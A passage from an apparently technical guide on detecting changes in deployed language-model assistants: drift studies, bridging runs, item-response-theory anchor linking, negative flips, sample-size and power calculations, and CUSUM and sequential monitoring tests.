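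*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model can keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the paper it criticised had tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite", and concluded that neither was really checking. They also criticised a programming test in which the newer GPT-4 lost marks for adding text around its code. The test checked whether the whole output ran as a program, not whether the code itself was correct.

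The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the paper, in which half the numbers are composite, so the all-prime test can't explain that fall. But the critics' composites were much harder to identify than those used by Chen and colleagues. The critics multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March model could therefore have recognised the easy composites while only guessing at the hard ones.

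The objection still holds for most of the decline. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a fall of 8.6 points instead of 32.9. Most of the measured drop therefore occurred because the model no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to, a change in behaviour that a different prompt might have reversed.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* acknowledges that a company whose product relied on the old behaviour would have had a real problem either way, but the distinction affects how to fix it. If the shop stores full answers and not just grades, its staff can see whether the April failures contain wrong facts or correct facts in a form that the rubric rejects. The GPT-4 comparison was between two named snapshots, so it shows what can happen to someone using an alias when the provider points it to a different snapshot, not that a snapshot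 itself changed.

### Thirty days of chatbot scores

In a more recent study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot set-ups twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The study used the ordinary chat websites, so it shows what a customer can see without control over the version. Each set-up rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 imaginary reforms, from 1 to 5. These ratings have no reference answers, so the study measures stability, not quality.

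Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per presidential action, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of that extra difference to the order of the items, which changed each day but was the same for both runs within a day. This is plausible, since a day's news rarely changes the merits of an old policy. A small change in the test can therefore look like a change in the system, so the version record should include the order of the items.

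After the first day, most of the chatbots drifted slowly. Mistral's changed abruptly on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service:

| Mistral's ratings of presidential actions | 13 to 26 September | 27 September to 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of comments (characters) | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average size of score, ignoring its sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
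| Average difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Average distance from the other chatbots' mean score | 0.85 | 0.51 |

On every day after the move, Mistral's confidence was lower and its comments were longer than on any day before it, so an average over the whole month would not describe the service before or after the move. The interface showed little change beyond a renamed option and, a day later, the loss of a separate "Think" setting. Mistral's documentation had named the family of models behind the old setting but doesn't state which model the new service uses, so the cause could be a new model, a new prompt, different tools or some combination.

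Vasilyev also found two shorter episodes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were also 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral ratings at both effort settings in the study. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 hadn't changed since July, and the model's answers about itself were the same as usual.

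The evidence for the Opus episode is weaker than the evidence for Mistral's change, because Vasilyev picked out the five days by looking at the ratings. A fairer comparison still found a difference on 11 of 12 measures. It compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all days from then on. All three episodes took place on consumer websites, where users can't choose a snapshot, so they don't show how often the models change for companies that call a snapshot through an API.

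### Rerunning the same prompts

Even a team that keeps careful version records can't see which hardware produced an answer, whether a safety filter altered it, or whether the provider is running a compressed copy of the model to save money. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a partial aid, a code called the system fingerprint. If the code changes, OpenAI has altered its configuration and answers may differ. A team should store the code for any model that has one, although it doesn't identify what changed.

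The shop can also send the provider the same set of prompts, with the same settings, at regular intervals. Any lasting change in the replies must then come from the provider's side.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for model changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint is one model at one provider. They requested one token of output, a word or part of a word, and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary a little between requests, so the team compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four of the companies about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

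Most endpoints don't return probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used only the text of the replies in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. With the temperature at zero, a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so a prompt normally gets the same first word every time. But for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the first word varies. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the first word then stays the same.

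The team sent each endpoint up to five such prompts, each three times a day. If a tie is even and nothing has changed, all three replies to a prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts on the same day is about 1 in 1,000. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. A public changelog confirmed only one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

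Hourly checks with either method cost less than a dollar a year per endpoint, but the methods don't work with every model. According to OpenAI, for example, GPT-6 Astra returns no probabilities and doesn't let customers set the temperature.

The shop can use a cruder method with any model. Each week, it sends the same 30 ordinary questions through the whole assistant. It also sends them straight to the model with a fixed prompt and fixed documents. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is probably in the shop's own software, prompt or documents. If both sets of answers change, the provider is more likely the cause. Running each question several times at the start shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

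Unchanged replies to the fixed prompts don't prove that customers are getting the same service. Direct calls to the model would have missed all three of the Claude Code changes, and short test questions sent through the product would have missed the bug in idle sessions. Replies can also change without getting worse. Chauvin and colleagues could often detect a change in a model after a single step of further training, which might make no difference to an answer about a kettle. When the replies change, people still have to grade the new answers to find out whether they are worse.

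## Comparing results when the test or the system changes

A team can compare a new round with a frozen or a rolling baseline. A frozen baseline is one fixed past result, such as January's score. A rolling baseline is the previous round's result, so the team compares March with February and April with March.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

Suppose an insurer's assistant passes 92% of a monthly sample in January, and the team investigates any fall of more than 1.5 points. The score then drops by one point a month:

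| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 92 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 86 |
| Change from the previous month | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change from January | – | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

With a rolling baseline, no alarm ever fires, although the failure rate has risen from 8% to 14%. With January frozen as the baseline, the alarm fires in March. (The example ignores sampling error. The next section covers how large a fall should count.)

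A frozen baseline becomes less relevant as traffic changes. Suppose the assistant keeps passing 92% of questions about home and car insurance, but the insurer starts selling travel cover. By July, travel questions make up 30% of the traffic and the assistant passes only 72% of them. The overall score is 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 72 = 86%, the same as in the first example, yet no type of answer has become worse. The insurer can't tell whether 72% is an improvement or a decline, because January's test contained no travel questions. Rerunning January's stored questions wouldn't help, for the same reason.

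Keeping both baselines makes sense because the frozen one reveals slow decline and the rolling one helps date a sudden drop. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on deployed language models, similarly recommends testing each update on a persistent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. When the product changes as much as the insurer's did, the team should also freeze a new baseline and measure how it relates to the old one.

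### Bridging runs

The insurer also has a stored test, on which its assistant scores 88%. The insurer writes a new test that includes travel questions and upgrades the assistant in the same month. The upgraded assistant scores 85% on the new test, which looks like a three-point drop.

A bridging run grades the same system under both the old and the new test, to measure the effect of the switch. Here the old assistant takes the new test and scores 82%:

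| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 88% | 82% |
| New assistant | not run | 85% |

apparent change = change in the system + change in the test

85 − 88 = (85 − 82) + (82 − 88) = 3 − 6 = −3

The old assistant scored six points lower on the new test than on the old one, and the new assistant scored three points higher than the old assistant on the new test. Without the bridging run, the insurer would have seen only a three-point drop and might have cancelled a good upgrade.

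It is just as risky to assume that the new version is better and blame any drop on the test. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, scores changed by an average of 8 points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

It is also worthwhile to fill the empty cell in the table by running the new assistant on the old test. If the assistant scores 91%, it has gained three points on both tests. If it scores 86%, it has become worse at the old questions and better at the new ones, so the size and even the direction of the overall change depend on how many of each the test contains.

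The insurer should run both assistants in the same period and mix their answers, so that graders can't tell which system wrote each one. The three-point gain also has sampling error. If the new test has 500 questions, and 45 answers improved while 30 got worse, the standard error of the gain is 1.7 points, so chance could still explain it. Errors also accumulate when the test changes repeatedly. If each bridging run estimates the effect of a new test with an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four test changes has a standard error of 4 points.

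### When the rubric changes on purpose

The same method works when the rubric changes, except that graders score the same outputs under both rubrics and the system doesn't have to run again. Suppose the shop decides that from April, an answer about returns must link to the returns form. In March, 90% of answers passed under the old rubric, and in April 87% pass under the new one. Graders then score March's 300 stored answers under the new rubric, and 85% pass. The assistant's pass rate under the new rubric has therefore risen by two points since March.

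March's original grades aren't enough to represent the old rubric in this comparison, because graders' standards may have changed since then. Grading the stored answers under both rubrics in the same weeks is safer. If the new rubric only adds a criterion, graders can mark each criterion separately, and a program can calculate both results from the same form. If it rewords a criterion, a grader who has just used the old wording may keep applying it under the new rubric. To avoid this, two graders can score each answer, one under each rubric, and swap rubrics halfway through so that one grader being stricter isn't mistaken for an effect of the rubric.

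A provider may withdraw the old model before the team has done a bridging run. If the team has kept the old outputs, it can still measure the full effect of a rubric change, since graders need only those outputs and the material that was available when the system produced them. A change of test is harder to measure because the old model can't answer the new questions. The team can instead give the old questions to the new system and have people grade its answers mixed with the stored ones. This compares the two systems fairly on the old questions, but it gives no evidence of how the old model would have handled the new questions about travel insurance. If only the old scores survive, the team can still run the old test on the new system, but to compare the scores it has to assume that the graders and rubric have stayed the same.

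### Linking tests through shared questions

Anchor items are questions that a team keeps unchanged across versions of a test so that it can link the scores. They let the insurer compare two versions of its assistant even if neither has taken both tests in full.

The simplest link is a mean shift. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions appear in both tests. The old assistant passed 84 of them and the new one passes 87:

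new assistant's estimated score on the old test = 88 + (87 − 84) = 91%

Since the new assistant scores 85% on the new test, that test is about six points harder. Both figures match the bridging run, but estimates from the anchors are much less precise. If six anchors went from fail to pass and three from pass to fail, the gain of three points has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 when both assistants answered all 500 questions. The anchors also have to resemble the rest of the test. If all 100 were about car insurance, they would link only the scores for car insurance.

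Like a fixed correction for a grader's severity, a mean shift fails near the top of the scale. Item response theory avoids this by modelling the chance of a pass from the ability of the system and the difficulty of the question. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which is the exam researchers' severity model reduced to those two terms:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a pass is 50%. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses this version.

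We can apply it to the bridging run by treating all questions within a test as equally hard. The old assistant scored 88% on the old test and 82% on the new one, which makes the new test 0.48 units harder. The new assistant's 85% on the new test then corresponds to about 90% on the old one, rather than the 91% from the mean shift, because the same improvement adds fewer percentage points when scores are closer to 100%.

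### How anchors fix the scale

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty *b*, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Two separately fitted tests can therefore have different zero points. If the anchors' average difficulty is 0.2 in the old fit and −0.4 in the new one, adding 0.6 to every ability and difficulty in the new fit puts both tests on the old scale.

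Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, a paper first released in 2025, use a version with three values for each question:

P(pass) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker systems, and *c* is the chance that a weak system passes anyway, for instance by guessing. With *a* in the model, the unit of the scale is arbitrary as well as its zero, so linking requires a stretch and a shift. The mean-sigma method gets both from the anchors' difficulties:

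difficulty on the old scale = *A* × new difficulty + *B*

*A* = old standard deviation / new standard deviation

*B* = old mean − *A* × new mean

If the anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.0 in the old fit and 0.8 in the new one, *A* is 1.25 and *B* is 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A question with a difficulty of 1.0 in the new fit has a difficulty of 1.95 on the old scale.

Shared models can link results from different sets of questions, just as shared questions can link results from different tests. Li and colleagues split the 5,600 questions they used from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, into 50 groups and fitted each separately to save computing time. Because every model had answered every question, the researchers could put the groups on the same scale by matching the average and spread of the models' abilities.

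When a test grows, a team can either refit everything or keep the values of the old anchor questions fixed. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues point out in *Growing Pains* (2026) that a complete refit shifts the scale, so earlier ability estimates stop being comparable. They kept the anchors' values fixed and added datasets one at a time, using results from more than 400 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 points on average. Errors were much larger when they chose only the most discriminating questions as anchors than when they chose anchors across the whole range of difficulty.

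These methods need many models. On one of the two collections Habba and colleagues used, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 18,000 simulated conditions, the faster fitting methods could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. The older methods could become impractical on large benchmarks.

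A programme that relies on human graders usually can't meet the requirement, because having 100 models answer 500 questions produces 50,000 answers to grade. The insurer could do it if software can check the answers reliably. Otherwise, a bridging run takes less work and requires fewer assumptions.

### Leaderboards, adaptive tests and a common scale

Public leaderboards do have results from enough models. Many rank models by their average score across several benchmarks, which gives every benchmark equal weight whatever it measures. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted a statistical model with a single general ability to two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covered 3,792 and 1,543 language models. All the benchmarks in both versions reflected that ability to some degree, but TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions,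 reflected it much less than most others in its version.

A statistical model with a single ability did not explain the older leaderboard well. Its misfit was 0.30 on a standard measure where values below 0.08 are acceptable, and still 0.21 after Federiakin allowed for two extra links between benchmarks. The newer leaderboard fitted acceptably after similar adjustments, but its ability estimates had a reliability of only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the marks an AI model could get by guessing raised the reliability to 0.79, which Federiakin still considers too low for high-stakes decisions.

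Adaptive testing uses question difficulties to shorten a test. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks another question that should be informative at that level. *Fluid Benchmarking*, a 2025 method from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each question by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Li and colleagues' method chooses at random among the five most informative questions and stops once the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, it used 41 questions on average and estimated ability with a typical error of 0.16, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. Using 100 random questions gave an error of 0.24.

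The advantage is smaller for a team that reports pass rates. When Li and colleagues converted the abilities back into percentages of correct answers, the adaptive test's typical error on HellaSwag was 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the 100 random questions. The random questions were more accurate on three of the five benchmarks, most clearly in school mathematics, where their error was 2.6 points, compared with 3.9 for an adaptive test that averaged 70 questions. An adaptive test still uses fewer questions, but as with active testing, each answer has to be graded before the next question can be chosen.

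Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked whole benchmarks instead of questions. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula, in which σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model:

score = σ( α × (*C* − *D*) )

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. To fix the scale, the team set α to 1 and *D* to 0 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if enough other models connect their benchmarks, so the team left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

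On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a model's overall score did not show which tasks it was better or worse at. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company that picked a model by its overall score could therefore choose badly for its own task. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

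### Do anchors keep their difficulty?

Every link through anchors assumes that the anchors are as hard for the new system as for the old one, apart from any real difference in ability. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 100 anchors have leaked into the new model's training data, and the model passes all 20 instead of the 84% it would otherwise have passed. Its anchor score rises by 3.2 points, enough to account for the whole apparent gain. The link also makes the new test look harder than it is. The same happens if engineers adjust the assistant until it passes the anchors.

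Even without a known leak, old difficulty estimates fit new models less well. For ARC, a test of school science, Li and colleagues fitted question difficulties using 2,998 models released before May 2024 and applied them to 322 later ones. At the strictest setting, the typical error in ability was 0.084 when the fitted and tested models came from the same period and 0.126 when the tested models were newer. The error in percentage correct rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Habba and colleagues simulated a growing test by adding existing datasets in random order, so their good results don't show how well anchors work after several years of new models.

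Anchors can also favour one family of models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that were easier for some families, such as Llama or Qwen, than for others after adjusting for ability. They kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences and used it to score models that had not been used to choose the questions. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places. Random sets of questions of the same size and similar content reversed only 11% to 25% of those pairs.

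On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected questions reversed no more pairs than random ones did, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. Some of the differences may reflect real skills that the adjustment missed, so the remaining questions aren't necessarily fairer. Still, when a team changes providers, a one-point gain on anchors could come from the choice of questions.

An anchor also stops linking tests if someone changes its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation significantly changed the difficulty of a third to a half of questions, even after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. An insurer that expands abroad therefore can't link its tests by translating the anchors.

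### Checking and retiring anchors

A team can test for each of these problems separately:

| Possible problem | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors leaked into training | Give both versions new questions that match the anchors in topic and difficulty | The new version gains on the anchors but not on the new questions |
| Engineers tuned the system to anchors | Keep some anchors hidden from the engineers | The gain appears only on the anchors they have seen |
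| Anchors favour one model family | Give the anchors to several models from each family, with similar overall scores | One family passes certain anchors far more often |
| Grading has changed | Regrade stored answers to the anchors | The same answers receive different grades |

Suppose both versions of the insurer's assistant pass 84% of the matching new questions, while the score on the anchor questions rises from 84% to 87%. The newer version has probably become familiar with the anchors without getting better at insurance. With 100 questions in each set, though, the difference could be due to chance, so the insurer should repeat the check with more questions before acting on the result.

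A sensible rule is to retire an anchor immediately if its question and answer have become public, if an engineer has used it to tune the system, or if its wording has changed. If a reference answer was wrong, the team can keep the anchor if it rescores the stored outputs of both versions. If the only evidence against an anchor is an unusual result, the team should wait for a second round to confirm it before retiring the anchor, since with many anchors a few will look odd by chance.

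An anchor that every version passes is no longer useful for linking, because it can't distinguish between the versions. Li and colleagues dropped questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly. A question about a serious fault can stay in the test as a safeguard even after it stops serving as an anchor.

The team should remove a retired anchor from both versions' results and recalculate the link. It should also decide which anchors to retire before it sees the effect on the comparison, or it may keep the questions that favour its new system. It needs to add new anchors while enough old ones remain to place them on the scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to do this when a model falls outside the range that the anchors cover. A search program generates questions that the model passes about half the time, and a panel of reference models then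 answers them to establish their difficulty on the existing scale.

Questions wear out more slowly when each is used less often. Li and colleagues' adaptive tests gave each question to fewer than 12% of models on average, whereas a fixed short test gives every model the same questions.

### Switches hidden by an average

Even with a perfect link, an average can conceal a large change. Suppose two versions of the insurer's assistant both pass 425 of the same 500 questions:

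| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 385 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 35 |

The score is 85% both times, but 80 answers, or 16%, have switched between pass and fail. Engineers call the 40 that went from pass to fail "negative flips". These can do disproportionate harm because customers and staff may have come to rely on those answers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared older and newer versions of two small open models. Each version answered 2,000 exam questions ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 points, but only 15.3% of questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse, meaning that they changed by more than Cacioli's estimate of the variation between runs. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably improving and 10.3% reliably getting worse.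 The losses clustered by subject, with Qwen 3 worse at law and Llama 3.1 worse at physics.

The Qwen result is stronger than the Llama result. Cacioli's threshold counts a change of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but if an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, its score on that question will change by at least that much in about half of all comparisons. Most of the Qwen changes were much larger, with a median of nine answers in ten, so luck can't explain them. The Llama changes were smaller, and the paper's counts for that pair conflict. The full-test percentages imply 426 changed questions, but the breakdown of questions that could show a change adds up to 591.

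A single run doesn't reliably show which answers have changed. For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared one answer per question from each version. The comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten runs. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that did show a reliable change. The insurer can estimate the ordinary rate of switching by running the old version twice. If 50 of 500 answers switch between those two runs, 80 switches after an update are only 30 more than usual. Inconsistent grading also adds switches.

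For assistants that can also refuse, pass a request to a person or carry out an action, Abbas and colleagues propose tracking the share of requests whose outcome changed:

drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions chose different outcomes

This comparison would reveal that an assistant has started approving claims it used to send to staff, even if its answers read as well as before. It can't detect an answer that changes from right to wrong, because both versions give an answer, so Abbas and colleagues pair it with grading for correctness.

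Once a team has graded both versions on the same questions, it can report all four counts in the table without any more grading. The negative flips are the first answers to read. If most of the insurer's 40 negative flips concern the deadline for filing a claim, the insurer has good reason to hold back the update, even though the average hasn't changed.

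## How often to review, and when a change is real

Two rounds of evaluation rarely give the same score, even when the assistant, test, rubric and graders haven't changed. A team therefore needs to decide in advance how large a drop in score counts as a real decline, and how long it can wait between rounds.

### How large a fall 300 answers can reveal

The shop grades 300 random answers in each round. If the true pass rate is 90% in both months:

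standard error of the difference = √( 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 300 ) = 2.4 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.8 points. When nothing has changed, 95% of pairs of rounds will differ by less than that. The shop's fall from 90% to 87% is only 3 points, so chance could easily explain it.

The 4.8-point threshold limits false alarms, but it also lets real declines through. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power, each round needs this many graded answers:

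*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 90% to 87%:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

With 300 answers a round, the shop would detect such a fall less than a quarter of the time. It would have 80% power only for a fall of about eight points or more. Reaching 80% power takes about 200 answers a round for a ten-point fall, 680 for a five-point fall and nearly 15,000 for a one-point fall.

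"No significant change" is therefore a weak statement about the shop's assistant. The 95% interval for the change from March to April runs from a fall of 8.1 points to a rise of 2.1. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that anyone who reports no change should also state how large a change the test could have missed. The shop's test could have missed a change of about eight points.

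The shop needs fewer answers if many earlier rounds have already established the 90% baseline. Only the new score then has much sampling error, so about 840 answers are enough to detect a three-point fall. Testing both versions on the same stored questions also reduces the number needed, because it cancels some of the noise. If 5% of the answers get worse and 2% get better, about 600 questions are enough.

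### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one case out of 20 when nothing has changed. A team that runs such a test every month has twelve chances a year to be unlucky. If the tests are independent:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If the team also tests five kinds of question separately, it runs 60 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 95%. That figure assumes the tests are independent. Comparisons with one frozen baseline aren't, because a January score that is high by chance makes every later month look like a decline. The exact figure will therefore differ, but false alarms remain a problem.

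Automated monitoring can make false alarms much more common, since a program can run a test after every new score. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, did this with an ordinary test at the 5% level for detecting changes in an automatic judge. On simulated streams of scores in which nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams with one dataset and 67% with another.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With twelve tests a year, the shop's threshold rises from 4.8 to 7.0 points, so it would miss even more real declines. Running fewer tests can also miss real changes. When Kaplan tried out a set of questions on seven aspects of a model's behaviour, the overall score did not move, although two of the aspects had clearly shifted. It is better to keep tracking the important kinds of question and to use methods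 that combine evidence from several rounds.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A basic control chart, or Shewhart chart, plots each round's score against fixed limits, usually three standard errors above and below the baseline. For the shop, the limits are 84.8% and 95.2%. Because each score is compared with the limits separately, the chart is good for detecting sudden, large drops but can miss a small decline for years.

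A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls from round to round:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + baseline − score − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the size of the fall the team wants to detect. It keeps chance dips from adding up. Not letting the running total drop below zero keeps good months from hiding a later decline. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and explains that teams set the alarm level by choosing the average time between false alarms.

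The table covers the shop from March to August. The allowance is 0.9 points, or half a standard error, and the alarm level is 8.7 points, or five standard errors. The last row is for a sequential test, which the next part explains.

| | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (%) | 90 | 87 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| Cumulative sum (alarm above 8.7) | 0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | **9.5** |
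| Sequential test (alarm at 20) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 18 | **70** | 115 |

Every score is inside the control chart's limits, and no two differ by as much as 4.8 points. But five scores in a row are below 90%, and the cumulative sum passes its alarm level in August.

A third kind of chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), mixes each new score with the previous average. With a weight of 20% on the new score, it would raise the alarm in July. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, calculates how many rounds each chart takes on average to raise an alarm. Its figures assume a known baseline and scores that follow a normal distribution:

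| Lasting change | Control chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard errors (0.9 points for the shop) | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 standard error (1.7 points) | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 standard errors (3.5 points) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 standard errors (5.2 points) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The chapter recommends using a control chart and a CUSUM together, since the control chart detects large changes sooner and the CUSUM detects small ones sooner.

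These settings suit a factory that takes many measurements a day. A team that runs monthly rounds would get one false alarm in 465 rounds, or 39 years, but would take ten months to notice a fall of one standard error. Lowering the CUSUM's alarm level from five standard errors to three would give a false alarm about every five years but cut the wait to about six months. In the shop's example, the alarm would then have come in June.

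The baseline also has to be accurate. Suppose the shop sets its baseline at 90% after a single lucky round, when the true rate is 88.3%. Later rounds will then average about one standard error below the baseline, and the CUSUM will raise a false alarm after ten rounds on average. The shop should set its baseline by averaging several stable rounds.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

A sequential test lets a team check its results as often as it likes while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes one that multiplies likelihood ratios. The shop first picks the decline it wants to detect, here from 90% to 87%. It starts at 1 and multiplies by a number for each graded answer:

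pass: 0.87 / 0.90 = 0.967

fail: 0.13 / 0.10 = 1.3

If the true pass rate is 90%, the product does not grow on average, because 0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however many times the shop checks it. In the table above, it passes 20 in July.

The sequential test is slow to detect a drop that follows a long stable period. In a typical month at 90%, the product shrinks to about 0.28 of its previous value. After a stable year, it would take about 13 months at 87% to reach 20, compared with two or three months from a fresh start. Resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1 fixes this, but the test then becomes a form of CUSUM, which has an average time between false alarms instead of a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising one. The sequential test is therefore most useful over a limited period, such as the weeks after a release,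 when a team wants to look every day and stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

Merad and colleagues offer a related tool called a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once. Their monitor raises an alarm when an interval lies entirely on the wrong side of a chosen limit. The intervals have to be wider to allow for repeated looks. By their formula, with a 5% risk, the bound is at best about 2.8 standard errors from the running average, compared with 1.6 for a one-sided test run only once. The monitor also reacts slowly after a long stable period because it averages the whole history, so they suggest averaging only recent rounds.

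In Li's experiments, a sequential test raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams, well below its limit of 10%. It detected a subtle change caused by a new version of the judge on 97% of streams with one dataset and 83% with the other. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, detected the change on only 8% and 40%, respectively. Li had calibrated that test to the same 10% limit, and it raised false alarms on 8% and 3% of the unchanged streams, so an overly strict alarm level doesn't explain the difference.

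Any of these guarantees can fail if real data break its assumptions, for instance because answers from the same conversation tend to fail together. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through detectors of this type, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends counting alarms on clean data before trusting a guarantee. Kaplan's null test is a version of this check that compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The shop can run a similar test by randomly splitting each stable month's answers in half and counting how often its rule reports a change between the halves.

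### How long to wait between rounds

A result loses value with age because the assistant, its inputs and the provider's service may all change. Zhang and Esposito model this as a random walk, in which quality moves up or down a little each week without a preferred direction. Let *P* be the variance of the estimate just after a round and *q* the variance of one week's movement. Variances of independent movements add up, so after *s* weeks:

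uncertainty = *P* + *qs*

Reviewing more often keeps this figure low but costs more. Suppose a team holds a round every *h* weeks. A round costs *c*, so grading costs *c*/*h* a week. The drift since the last round grows from zero to *qh*, with an average of *qh*/2. If each unit of variance costs the business κ a week in bad decisions, then:

weekly cost = *c*/*h* + κ( *P* + *qh*/2 )

The first part falls as *h* grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two rates of change cancel, at *c*/*h*² = κ*q*/2, which gives the best interval:

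*h* = √( 2*c* / (κ*q*) )

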